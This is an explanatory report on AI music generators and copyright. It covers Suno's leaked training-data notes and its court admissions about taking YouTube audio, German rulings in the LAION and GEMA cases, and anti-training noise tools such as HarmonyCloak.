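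Kenneth Blume, the producer formerly known as Kenny Beats, tagged Suno in a post on X and called the people who work there "true losers", Ross reported. He accused them of stealing from struggling musicians and destroying their work and dreams. Months later, on 1 December, Catlin (2026) reported in *Hip-Hop Producer Kenny Beats Challenges AI Music CEO to a Fight* that Blume had challenged Suno's chief executive, and anyone who works for him, to a brawl in New York.

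Suno's court filing supports Blume's complaint that the company took music without asking. It is harder to establish how much money musicians lose to AI music. A study cited by Music Business Worldwide estimated that generative AI could take 24% of music creators' revenues by 2028. This is a forecast, and CISAC, the global body for authors' societies, commissioned the study and represents the people who would lose the money.

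Figures from the streaming service Deezer point to a smaller effect so far. In April 2026 Deezer was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 44% of new uploads, but they accounted for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer judged 85% of those streams to be fraudulent and paid nothing for them. If the rest came from real listeners, their streams of AI music made up 0.15–0.45% of all streams on the service. These figures leave out people who listen on Suno and video makers who generate a soundtrack instead of licensing one.

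Less famous musicians reacted too. *20 Million Songs Exposed in AI Training Data*, a blog post by giacomo.mov, names the rapper Backxwash and the rock band Titus Andronicus among those who objected. It also reports that someone found 295 matches for the musician Quadeca across eight datasets, and that he replied "Yayyyyy!" The matches reportedly included videos and lyrics as well as releases. The music tool covers only four datasets, so the count must include material from other parts of AI Watchdog.

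Vince Valholla, who owns the label Valholla Records, said he had found more than 100 songs from its catalogue. He thought artists and labels had no way to fight back until the major labels' lawsuits were over.

Few of these posts contained a specific demand. SZA's complaint about missing legal protection implies that she wants new laws, and Derek Clegg had told The Atlantic that he would opt out of training if he could. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, says labels licensed its members' recordings to Suno and Udio, and it has gone to court over payment and credit for those members. "Licensed" does not always mean that the musicians agreed, because a label that owns a recording may be able to license it without asking the people who played on it.

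Artists can in principle opt out of a link list, but doing so has little effect. The DISCO-10M paper, from ETH Zurich, offers to remove links on request and suggests that artists could also take the video or song down from YouTube or Spotify, so that the link stops working. Removing a link does not affect copies of the list that people have already downloaded. Taking the song down does more to prevent future downloads, but it also hides the song from listeners.

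### Musicians and companies that want AI music

Before the investigation came out, some musicians had argued for using AI. In April 2026 Diplo told other producers in a post that he would not "candy coat the future". EDM Dance Directory reproduced the post under a headline that summed up his message as adapt or become an Uber driver. The site contrasted him with the producer Flying Lotus, who expects AI to increase demand for human singers and instrumentalists and urged musicians to "be better than the machine". Both were predicting how AI would affect musicians' work, which is a separate question from whether developers should ask permission before training.

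The author of STVDIO's article is a musician who found his own songs in two of the datasets. He wrote that he was excited about AI but unsettled by the datasets' "cold disregard for music and copyright". He wants companies to license music and pay for it, and he recommends four services that he says do:

- ElevenLabs, which has agreements with independent labels and publishers
- Mozart AI, which uses ElevenLabs' model
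- ACE-Step, which combines licensing agreements with copyright-free libraries
- Stable Audio, which has agreements with Warner and Universal

This is a list of recommendations, not an audit of anyone's training data. STVDIO's note that Stable Audio also uses the Free Music Archive appears outdated.

The post by giacomo.mov has a different commercial interest behind it, as it appears on the site of OneMoreShot.ai, which sells AI-generated music videos. giacomo.mov tells musicians that AI video is "cleaner" than AI music because it creates pictures from text prompts, but AI music generators also work from text prompts. The comparison depends on the material each developer trained on, and giacomo.mov acknowledges later in the post that some video generators train on scraped content.

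### The defence offered by LAION and Sleeping AI

When the two large link lists were released, their makers said in their defence that they were publishing links and song details that were already public, that they shared no audio, and that they had done the work for research.

LAION also says it is not responsible for what people find at the links and its researchers do not inspect individual songs. It advises against industrial use and warns that its datasets are meant for scientific or safety analysis by qualified researchers. Most of the uses it suggests, such as recommending music or recognising tempo, do not produce competing songs, but generation does.

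Sleeping AI's defence is harder to reconcile with its paper. Ahmed and colleagues write that they scraped Genius "for research and scientific purposes under European law". But the paper's title calls Sleeping-DISCO-9M a dataset for pre-training, the main, large-scale stage of training a model, in generative music modelling. The paper advertises "YouTube links to download audio clips" and claims that the dataset matches the quality and scale of big labs' private datasets. Ahmed and colleagues clearly expected users to download the audio and train generators on it, though their licence bars commercial use.

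STVDIO argues that the research label and the disclaimers give both groups "plausible deniability" by shifting the blame to whoever downloads the audio. That is a fair description, but the makers did not necessarily break the law, because academics also build music generators and European law gives researchers considerable freedom to copy.

STVDIO also reported that Sleeping AI shut down its website within about a week of the Atlantic article. STVDIO gave no reason and did not say whether the dataset had disappeared as well. The team had uploaded the dataset to Hugging Face, so closing the website would not by itself have removed it. Anyone who had downloaded the dataset would still have a copy.

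### Kneschke v. LAION

They rely on the European text-and-data-mining exception, which allows some copying for automated analysis. Germany has two versions of it. Section 44b of its Copyright Act lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Section 60d covers non-commercial research organisations, and owners cannot opt out of it.

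Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer, is testing both versions in a lawsuit against LAION over a dataset of addresses and descriptions for 5.85 billion images. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) gives the facts in an English version of a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice. LAION started with an existing list of image addresses and descriptions. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the images, including a preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website. It used software to check whether each image matched its description, then published the addresses and descriptions of those that did. The published dataset contains no images, so Kneschke is suing over the copy that LAION made for the check.

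He lost in Hamburg in September 2024 and again on appeal on 10 December 2025, according to the appeal court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). The appeal judges agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but held that both versions of the exception allowed the copying.

The judges reasoned that checking whether a picture matches its description is an automated analysis under section 44b, regardless of how the dataset is used later. The agency's website prohibited automated programs, but in ordinary English prose. According to the case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court found that software in 2021 could not have interpreted this as a ban on data mining.

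In applying section 60d, the court accepted that LAION is a research organisation and that building the dataset was applied research. Companies' ability to use the dataset did not change this, because openly published research is available to everyone.

The case then went to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, says the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy. He stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, and that it was irrelevant whether anyone had later trained on it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

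Koch said that the court would have to refer any open questions about the underlying EU directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the German court as poised to do so. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the court's decision, but the court may refer questions to the Court of Justice that day instead of issuing a judgment. As of 5 December, the Hamburg appeal judgment is the latest ruling.

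The EU court already has a related case, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google over its Gemini chatbot. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), a non-binding recommendation to the judges, called the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. A musician whose only evidence is a match in The Atlantic's tool could face the same objection. Szpunar discussed training anyway and concluded that it involves copying protected works. He still considers most AI training permissible, according to dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026).

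### What the case means for lists of songs

Kneschke's lawsuit is about copying, so its relevance to each song list depends on what the makers copied to build it:

| Dataset | What its makers copied |
|---|---|
| LAION's image dataset | Images, to compare them with their descriptions |
| DISCO-10M | Song previews and the audio of videos, to compare them with each other |
| LAION-DISCO-12M | Song details; LAION describes no download of audio |
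| Sleeping-DISCO-9M | Song pages from Genius, including lyrics |

LAION is in a stronger legal position with its song list than with its images. It took the title and video for "Low Tide" from the same YouTube Music entry, so it did not need to download the song to check that they matched. If it made no copy of the recording, the songwriter cannot bring the copying claim that Kneschke brought over LAION's image dataset. She could still object to the published link, but his case does not address links.

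Sleeping AI faces more legal risk, because lyrics are protected works and its team copied them from across Genius. The research exception may cover this, since one of the three authors works at a research centre of Leibniz University Hannover and the Hamburg judges did not think a link to AI training ruled the exception out. However, the team bypassed Genius's technical protection, whereas Kneschke's agency had only posted a written prohibition. A court could decide that a technical barrier makes the pages unlawful to copy, or that it counts as a machine-readable opt-out.

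The Hamburg court based its decision about the opt-out on what software could interpret in 2021. By the time these lists came out, in November 2024 and June 2025, language models could easily read a website's terms. A written prohibition like the one that failed in Kneschke's case might therefore be valid against a newer dataset, at least under section 44b.

None of this gives much help to a company that uses a list to download recordings for a commercial generator. It can't rely on section 60d, which requires a non-commercial purpose, and section 44b applies only to works it can lawfully access. In GEMA's case against Suno, the Munich court found that Suno had no lawful access to songs it took from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions, as The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported. Under the rulings so far, publishing a list of songs can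 be lawful in Germany even if using it to download them for a commercial generator is not.

### Adding inaudible noise to spoil training

Some musicians have looked for protection outside the courts. HarmonyCloak, from researchers at the University of Tennessee, makes inaudible changes to a recording that are meant to stop a model from learning from it. Landes describes the treated songs as "effectively unlearnable" in *Millions of Copyrighted Songs Were Fed to AI Music Generators*.

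The method takes advantage of how training works. A model changes most when its predictions are poor. HarmonyCloak looks for a very quiet noise that makes the recording easy for a model to predict, so that training has little left to correct:

choose the noise that minimises L(recording + noise), while keeping the noise inaudible

Here L is the training penalty from the first section. For a model that predicts tokens, the strength of the correction at each step is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. At the point in the chorus of "Low Tide" where p was 0.02, the correction had a strength of 0.98. If the noise raised p to 0.90, the strength would fall to 0.10. The model would then learn about a tenth as much from that moment, and it would be picking up on the noise instead of the tune.

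The musician Benn Jordan's tool, Poisonify, also adds noise that listeners are not supposed to notice, but this noise is meant to make software misidentify sounds, for instance by mistaking one instrument for another. A model trained on the recording would then connect sounds with the wrong words.

Both tools rely on noise that people are unlikely to hear, but compressed formats such as MP3 save space by discarding that kind of sound. A song on YouTube has been compressed before a developer downloads it, and converting it into audio tokens removes more detail. The noise has to survive both steps. Researchers have found that ordinary JPEG compression can undo much of the protection that similar noise gives images.

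The noise also has to work on a model that the musician has never seen. HarmonyCloak's developers tested it on research models such as MuseGAN, which is much older and simpler than Suno's current system, so good results there are weak evidence that it would work on Suno. An AI developer who obtained one of these tools could also treat thousands of songs with it and train a filter to remove the noise. Because the musician has to choose the noise before releasing the song, the AI developer can keep trying new filters on the same file for years.

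A developer also needs only one untreated copy of a song. If the singer of "Low Tide" treats her own upload, the model can still learn the song from an original posted by a fan or an untreated version on a compilation.

Neither tool can help with songs that developers have already collected. Treating "Low Tide" now would not change a company's existing copies or what a model has learned from them. Treatment could help if the song is in a link list but nobody has downloaded the audio yet. The singer would have to delete the old video, which would break the listed link, and upload a treated version at a new address. Deleting the old video would provide most of the protection against that list, even without the noise.

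## What Suno's leaked code and court filings revealed, July to October 2026

On 15 July 2026, a month after The Atlantic's investigation, 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* described source code that a hacker had taken from Suno. Notes in the code listed the sources of the music Suno had collected and the number of hours from each. By October, Suno had also admitted in two court filings that it took training audio from YouTube.

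The hacker, who goes by ellie.191, got into Suno's systems through a single employee. According to Slashdot's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, which quotes 404 Media, the hacker used the Shai-Hulud worm, which steals login details for GitHub and cloud services. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry in a database of data breaches, dates the theft to 25 November 2025 and counts more than 55 million email addresses in the stolen data.

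Some customers in a sample the hacker provided confirmed their details to 404 Media. This is good evidence that the breach happened, but it doesn't prove that all of the code is genuine.

### Nine datasets and their hours

404 Media found the lengths, in hours, of nine datasets that Suno had created. The sources in the table are partly inferred from the names in the code.

| Name in the code | Likely source | Hours | Share |
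|---|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music, with descriptive tags | 152,162 | 40% |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 | 30% |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock media library | 62,117 | 16% |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 | 5% |
| genius_hq | Songs with pages on the lyrics site Genius | 17,615 | 5% |
| deezer | Deezer, a streaming service | 12,287 | 3% |
| jamendo | Jamendo, a site for independent music | 3,726 | 1% |
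| free sound | Freesound | 410 | 0.1% |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet-music site | 103 | 0.03% |

The datasets from YouTube, Pond5, Genius and Deezer come to 358,060 hours, or about 41 years of continuous music. All nine datasets come to 381,813 hours, or nearly 44 years.

Some recordings may be in more than one dataset. If everything in "youtube_music" is also in "ytm_tagged", the total falls to about 268,000 hours, or 31 years.

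Another file gives the number of recordings in the "youtube_music" dataset as 2,013,545 "music clips". Their average length is

113,879 hours × 60 ÷ 2,013,545 clips ≈ 3.4 minutes

The clips average 3.4 minutes, about the length of a whole song rather than an excerpt, which fits the Munich court's finding that Suno needed complete recordings. The average is approximate because the hours and the number of clips come from different files, which Suno may have updated at different times.

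Genius publishes lyrics, so Suno probably got the audio for "genius_hq" from somewhere else. Its 17,615 hours would be about 311,000 songs at 3.4 minutes each. "Sleeping-DISCO-9M" had said in 2025 that large developers scraped lyrics and song details and used them to collect audio, and "genius_hq" looks like an example.

Suno also wanted recordings of voices. According to Slashdot, some of the code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs. Other code identified 420,000 podcasts with at least five half-hour episodes, and Suno sought to download roughly a million hours of them. It may have planned to take five half-hour episodes from each podcast, which would total 1,050,000 hours. The code doesn't show how much of this audio Suno downloaded, and none of the nine datasets has a name that suggests podcasts.

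### Why the leaked figures are incomplete

The nine datasets are too small to be everything Suno trained on. Their 381,813 hours would be about 6.7 million recordings of 3.4 minutes each. Suno (2026) told an American court on 1 September that it had shown its program "tens of millions of instances of different kinds of recordings". Even 20 million would be about three times the number in the leaked notes.

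Suno may have collected more music after writing the notes, or 404 Media may have seen only some of them. The word "instances" could also mean that Suno counted the same recording more than once. The leaked hours probably reflect how much music Suno had in those datasets at one point.

The figures are also a reason not to assume that Suno trained on any particular obscure song. In 2024 Suno said it had trained on "essentially all" music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, which would probably include "Low Tide", the invented song from the earlier sections. But the two YouTube datasets would hold only about 4.7 million recordings, less than 5% of the more than 100 million songs on Spotify in 2023. If Suno collected popular music first, a little-known song could easily have been missing at that stage.

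### Whether Suno used The Atlantic's four datasets

None of the dataset names that 404 Media published matches any of the four collections in The Atlantic's search tool. This isn't surprising for the two largest, because the code appears to be from 2023 and 2024, probably before either list came out.

The FMA dataset had been available since 2017, so its absence from the notes is more informative. The notes list Freesound and Jamendo, two other sites where musicians share work under Creative Commons licences, and Suno would have had little reason to leave out the Free Music Archive if it had used it. This is still only mild evidence that Suno didn't use it, since 404 Media didn't publish all the code.

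A link list is harder to rule out, because a developer who used one would still download the audio from YouTube and might well store it in a folder called "youtube_music". The name indicates that the audio came from YouTube, but Suno could have found the videos through its own searches, the anonymous list or DISCO-10M, the ETH Zurich list from 2023. The a cappella searches show that at least some of the code looked for videos directly.

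For musicians, the leak makes it more likely that Suno used songs on YouTube, whether or not anyone had listed them.

### What the code can't show about a released model

According to Slashdot, Suno says it trained its models on publicly available music files and metadata, and that this was fair use. In that defence, Suno doesn't dispute the leaked figures.

The age of the code matters more, since it was probably at least 18 months old when 404 Media described it. Suno released version 3 of its model in March 2024, version 3.5 in May and version 4 in November, so the notes may well describe music used for one or more of these versions. But the published notes don't connect any dataset to a particular version.

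A developer may also collect recordings without training on them. One of Suno's notes reads "non-music will be filtered out". UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that only "a portion" of what Suno collected became training data. Comments in code can describe plans that nobody carried out, or remain after the data has changed.

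The record companies had better evidence because they got access to Suno's training data through their lawsuit and searched it with audio fingerprinting. On 21 May 2026, almost two months before the leak became public, they asked to add more than 61,000 recordings to the case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit*. A fingerprint match is direct evidence that a recording was in the data Suno had kept, even if the notes in Suno's code are old or incomplete.

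Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* suggested that the leak could strengthen the record companies' case. The leak probably added little about the copying from YouTube, because Suno had already told the companies about it in May 2025. It was more useful to people outside the case. In June 2026 Suno was still trying to keep the total number of its training files secret, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony urge court to reject Suno’s bid*.

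### How stream ripping gets past YouTube's player

The record companies explain in their complaint that a YouTube video has a page address, which the listener sees, and a media file address, which YouTube hides by encrypting it. The encryption method changes from time to time, so people call it a rolling cipher.

When someone opens the page for "Low Tide", YouTube's player finds the file and plays it as it arrives, without giving the listener a permanent copy. YouTube offers paying subscribers downloads but restricts how they can use them. Stream-ripping software also finds the file, but saves it in an ordinary form that the user can copy without limit.

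The record companies say the cipher encrypts the file's address, not the music. Anyone can still listen to the song on the page for free. This is one reason the two sides disagree about whether section 1201, the US provision on circumventing access controls, covers what Suno did.

Suno used yt-dlp, a free, open-source program that saves video and audio from websites. It is based on an older program, youtube-dl. These programs also have uncontroversial uses, such as saving a copy of one's own video.

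How yt-dlp deals with the cipher remains unsettled in the American case. Judge F. Dennis Saylor wrote on 18 August 2026 that the tools might reach the recordings through authorised means or bypass YouTube's measure altogether, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The Munich court had found less than three weeks earlier that Suno bypassed it.

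The leaked code also suggested that Suno downloaded songs from YouTube through proxies supplied by Bright Data, a company that sells data-collection services. A proxy passes on a request so that it seems to come from another computer. Spreading thousands of requests across many addresses makes them harder for a website to notice and block.

### Suno's admissions in September and October

Suno first formally admitted downloading YouTube audio for training, using yt-dlp, in its 1 September 2026 answer to the record companies' amended complaint. In its 2024 answer, Suno had referred to the open internet without naming any website.

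The record companies had accused Suno of using both yt-dlp and youtube-dl. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* points out that Suno named only yt-dlp in its answer, although it had mentioned both when it told the companies about the downloads in May 2025.

On 20 October, Suno answered a second lawsuit, over 60,202 more recordings. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) summarises the filing, in which Suno again admitted using yt-dlp to get training audio from YouTube but denied that this was unlawful. Suno also said that it lacked knowledge about who owned the recordings.

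The admission establishes that Suno used YouTube audio for training, but not how much it used, which songs, or for which versions of the model. The record companies allege that "many (if not all)" of the copyrighted recordings in Suno's training data came from YouTube. The leaked notes fit "many" better than "all", because YouTube accounts for about 70% of the hours, while Pond5, Deezer and other sources make up the rest. The published evidence for those other sources still comes mainly from the leak.

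Suno had also said in 2024 that it respected paywalls, password protections and similar barriers. YouTube lets people listen without paying or logging in, so Suno can argue that taking music from the site was consistent with this statement. But few readers would have understood from it that Suno was saving permanent files from a streaming service. The statement's accuracy depends on whether the rolling cipher counts as a similar barrier.

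Udio had made a similar admission in April 2026. It said it acquired "some of its training data" with yt-dlp, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training*.

Suno's terms of service, published on 10 August 2026, prohibit users from obtaining its songs except through its own download channel, and give "recording or stream ripping" as examples of prohibited methods.

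### Whether v6 learned from the older models

Suno released its v6 models on 9 September 2026. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, said that v6 was "trained entirely from scratch" on different data, with none from Universal or Sony. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, he described the training data as music licensed from partners plus user data. The partners were Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, although Suno had only begun to add BMG's music.

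Universal and Sony filed their second lawsuit nine days later. They argue that v6 still depends on their recordings through "knowledge distillation", in which a new model learns from an older one. *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* ("Suno defends itself in the media against the majors' new lawsuit"; Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that they call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They also say that training on an infringing model's output launders the infringement, according to the Taiwanese news report *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026).

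Applied to "Low Tide", the alleged route would look like this:

1. Suno trains version 4 on "Low Tide" and millions of other recordings.
2. A user asks version 4 for a folk ballad, and it generates a new song.
3. Suno includes the new song in the training data for v6.
4. v6 learns patterns from the new song, some of which version 4 had learned from "Low Tide".

In most cases v6 would learn only general patterns this way. But if v4 had memorised the tune and reproduced it in the new song, v6 could learn the tune as well.

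Brody's statement that Suno trained v6 from scratch does not rule out training it on songs that an older model generated. Training from scratch normally means only that a model's parameters start out random instead of being copied from an earlier model.

Suno called the accusations fundamentally flawed in fact and law. In the statement, which Schwarzkopp quoted in German, Suno said it had trained v6 on content licensed from its partners, on interactions that included its community's "contributions and preference signals", and on its team's accumulated knowledge. Schwarzkopp took this as confirmation that Suno had trained v6 on output from its older models.

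That reading goes further than the statement. "Contributions" could mean generated songs, but it could also mean lyrics or prompts. At the launch, Suno had said that the user data consisted of users' preferences, not audio they uploaded. Songs generated by Suno aren't uploads, so that description doesn't clearly exclude them. Suno's terms of service also allow it to use both what users submit and what its models generate to improve its models.

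Preferences can involve the older models' songs too. Suno generates two songs for each request and learns from which one the user prefers. Its public statements don't explain the method in detail, but a common one is to train a separate program to give songs scores. If a user prefers song A to song B, the penalty is

L = −log σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns the difference into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.7, the program gives A a 62% chance of being the favourite, and the penalty is about 0.47. Training adjusts the scores to lower the penalty. The developer can then adjust the music generator to produce songs with higher scores.

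To learn from this choice, the scoring program has to process songs A and B, both of which an older Suno model may have generated. The new generator doesn't have to copy either song, but the preferences it is trained to satisfy would come partly from listeners' reactions to the older model's music. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) similarly reported that Suno had used "technical and preference learnings" from its earlier models. This would influence v6 much less than training it to imitate the older models' songs.

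The record companies' first lawsuit complicates their argument, because in it they said they were not currently alleging that Suno's outputs infringed their recordings. If a generated song doesn't infringe, training v6 on it doesn't obviously copy their music again. The companies would have to show either that the original copying also makes the later model unlawful or that the generated songs contain parts of their recordings.

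Universal and Sony identified the 60,202 recordings in the second lawsuit in the training data they examined for their 2024 case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They had already asked to add a similar number in May, almost four months before Suno released v6. The recordings therefore don't show that Suno used either company's music directly for v6.

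Fingerprinting is also unlikely to settle the dispute. It can find a copy of an existing recording, but a newly generated song would usually have a different fingerprint, even if the model learned from that recording. The companies would need records of which songs and preferences Suno used for v6.

Musicians signed to one of Suno's partners may have an easier way to find out whether Suno trained directly on their recordings. Brody said that Warner had chosen which music to hand over, so a Warner artist could ask the label whether it included hers.

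## How closely generators reproduce songs, and the Munich judgment of July 2026

Suno has admitted that it trained on music from YouTube, but this doesn't establish whether its generator reproduces any of that music. Most of the evidence on reproduction comes from people who tried to make a generator copy a song. Their tests can show that copying happens, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens when someone just asks for a folk ballad.

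### The record companies' paired examples

In his article for The Atlantic, Reisner compared a Suno track with Michael Jackson's "Thriller". The record companies that sued Suno and Udio in 2024 had also paired AI-generated tracks with famous recordings, and one of their prompts included the phrase "king of pop". The phrase points to Jackson without naming him, but it doesn't describe a tune, so it can't by itself explain an output with the tune of a particular song.

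Other prompts included more identifying details. *Copyright Allegations Levied Against Music Generators*, a summary of the two lawsuits by the law firm Akin Gump, quotes one that reads "canadian smooth male singer 2004 jazz pop buble sway latin mambo minor key". The companies said the result sounded like Michael Bublé. The resemblance is unsurprising because the prompt includes his surname without the accent and the title of "Sway", a song he recorded. It suggests that the generator had learned to connect his name with his sound. But a new voice that resembles his is not a copy of his recording, and a song in his style does not necessarily copy any composition.

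The companies called these "targeted prompts" and used the pairs mainly as evidence of what the generators had trained on. Akin Gump reports that the companies accused the outputs themselves of infringing copyright, but in their first case against Suno they have said they do not currently make that claim.

Suno was given the lyrics to "Johnny B. Goode", so only the music in the output counts as evidence. A pair of recordings also doesn't show how many attempts produced nothing similar. Suno told Reisner that reproductions of training data "should not happen", but didn't say how often they do.

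### What GEMA entered into Suno

The case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society, provides some of the missing numbers. The regional court in Munich (LG München I) recorded which prompts GEMA's staff and lawyers had used, and how many times.

They tested versions 3.5 and 4 with six songs: Helene Fischer's "Atemlos durch die Nacht" ("Breathless Through the Night"), two songs by Boney M., two by Alphaville, and Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5", of which only the chorus was at issue. For each song they entered the original lyrics, the title and a short description of the style, but specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno returns two tracks for every prompt.

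| Song | Style entered | Identical prompts | Tracks | Lowest possible share of clear copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 | 0.3% |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 | 0.4% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 28 | 3.6% |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 | 4.2% |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 | 6.3% |
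| "Mambo No. 5" | Latino pop | 4 | 8 | 12.5% |

GEMA chose for the lawsuit the one track per song that it thought showed the copying most strikingly. The last column assumes that this track was the only clear copy, so the rate for "Mambo No. 5" is one track in eight, or 12.5%.

### How often the songs came back

The true shares could be much higher. GEMA said that its other prompts for these songs had also consistently produced infringing tracks. Suno disputed this, and GEMA did not submit the other tracks to the court. For "Atemlos", the share of copies could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%.

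The four songs with few prompts are more informative than they look. Suppose that every track had a 1% chance of being a clear copy, whichever song GEMA was testing. The chance of getting at least one copy in n tracks would be

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If one in every hundred tracks Suno generated for a song were a copy, the chance of getting at least one copy would be 97% for the 352 "Atemlos" tracks, but only 8% for the eight "Mambo No. 5" tracks. The chance of getting at least one copy of each of the six songs would be about 1 in 1,900. So Suno probably copied at least some of these songs more often than once in a hundred tracks.

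But GEMA also chose the songs. Only 338 of the 3,779 prompts it entered concerned these six. If it tried many songs and sued over the ones that Suno copied most readily, the results are weak evidence about the rest of its repertoire. GEMA's *Audio samples* page, where visitors can compare Suno tracks with well-known songs, adds three examples by the duo Modern Talking that were not part of the lawsuit. The page doesn't list the number of attempts for any of its nine examples.

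The test also provides almost no information about how Suno responds to ordinary prompts. Few people who want a new song enter the complete lyrics and title of an existing one, although some do so to make cover versions. All six songs are also old hits, so Suno's training data probably contained several versions of each. These results can't be used to estimate how often Suno would reproduce the invented song "Low Tide" if it has appeared online only once and nobody enters its lyrics.

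The Munich court wrote that Suno would reach a public even if only every 4th or 176th prompt produced a song substantially like the original. The court took these figures from the numbers of prompts for "Mambo No. 5" and "Atemlos", and they are not measured rates of copying.

### What the judges heard

At the hearing on 9 March 2026, LG München I played all the originals and all six Suno tracks. The judges decided that they could assess the similarities themselves, as average listeners, and refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert. They also used transcriptions from experts hired by the two sides.

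The legal test did not require an exact copy. The judges asked whether at least one original element of each composition was recognisable in the track, and found that it was in all six. How close the tracks came varied:

- **"Big in Japan":** every note of the verse melody has a counterpart in Suno's version, with small changes in rhythm.
- **"Forever Young":** Suno doubled the speed of the beat, but the first verse melody differs by only one passing note.
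- **"Atemlos":** the tempo and key are the same, and the chorus melody is nearly identical. The introduction is missing.
- **"Mambo No. 5":** some notes are a semitone lower, which to the judges sounded like slightly flat singing.
- **"Daddy Cool":** the track simplifies the bass riff and changes some of the answering phrases, but keeps their rhythm.
- **"Rasputin":** the rhythm is the same, but the chorus works like a lower harmony part to the original tune.

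"Rasputin" is the weakest evidence of the six. Parts of its verse resemble a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim", which a model could have learned from other recordings. The Boney M. chorus has no equivalent in the folk song, but Suno's melody departs noticeably from the original there. The Alphaville songs are much stronger evidence, because long stretches of melody match almost note for note.

GEMA's claim covered only the music. The words in the Suno tracks came from GEMA's own prompts, so they could not have shown that Suno's model had stored anything.

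### How the court inferred memorisation

LG München I did not examine the model's parameters. It concluded from the outputs that the model had memorised the six songs.

The court started from the fact, which Suno did not dispute, that all six songs were in the training data. The prompts contained the lyrics but not the music, yet the outputs contained long and complex passages of the same music. The court ruled out chance, which Suno had not offered as an explanation, and found that Suno had given no other plausible explanation for the similarities.

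A rough calculation supports the court's view that the matches were unlikely to be chance. Suppose a chorus melody has 20 notes, and the style leaves three equally likely choices for each. There are then 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible melodies. Someone who generated 352 tracks at random would have about a 1 in 10 million chance of matching the melody. Real melodies are more predictable than this and a match need not be perfect, which raises the odds, but the outputs matched over many more than 20 notes, which lowers them.

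Suno told the court that the training data could contain different versions of a work, and that the model would then learn a stronger connection between details such as the title or lyrics and the work's musical properties. It said that if a user entered details that were rare in the training data, the outputs would mostly have similar properties. Suno did not call this memorisation, but the process it described closely resembles how a model memorises a song.

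Suno argues in the American lawsuits that a model can learn a tune from any recording of it. This argument doesn't help much against GEMA, which represents the composers, because a cover version contains the same composition.

#### Why a memorised song comes out slightly different

Suno argued that GEMA had not shown regurgitation, which it defined as an exact copy. It also said its system is meant to produce creative variation and doesn't reliably return the same song. The court replied that the neural networks always calculate the same probabilities from the same input, and that chance enters only afterwards, when the system selects from the possible tokens. Different outputs therefore don't rule out memorisation.

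The effect of those choices is large. Suppose a model has learned ten seconds of "Low Tide" so well that it gives the correct token a probability of 99% every time. At 200 tokens per second, the rate used by the open model MusicGen, the chance of choosing all 2,000 correctly is

0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 500 million

Most of the wrong tokens might change only the sound's texture, leaving the song recognisable. A definition that requires an exact copy would therefore miss nearly every reproduction by a system that chooses tokens at random, even if the model had learned the song extremely well.

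#### Why the parameters count as a copy

Suno also argued that parameters are only numbers spread across the model, and that no separate object in them can be identified as the song. The court compared this with an MP3 file, which stores a reduced version of a recording, and with certain JPEG files, which scatter a picture's information through the file. Both count as copies. Under German law, a copy must be physically fixed, and people must be able to perceive it, if necessary with technical help. The parameters are on a server, and a user can hear the music by entering a prompt.

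Suno said that no "parameter player" exists that could read a song directly from the model. The court thought none was necessary, since the music generator makes the song audible. A model that had learned only general patterns from "Low Tide" would not contain the song, so this reasoning doesn't make the whole model a copy of everything it trained on.

### Whether GEMA provoked the copying

Suno accused GEMA of deliberately provoking the results with thousands of complex prompts over several months. It said the lyrics' syllable count and stresses determined the melody's rhythm and contour, and that entering a song's complete original lyrics was neither normal nor intended use.

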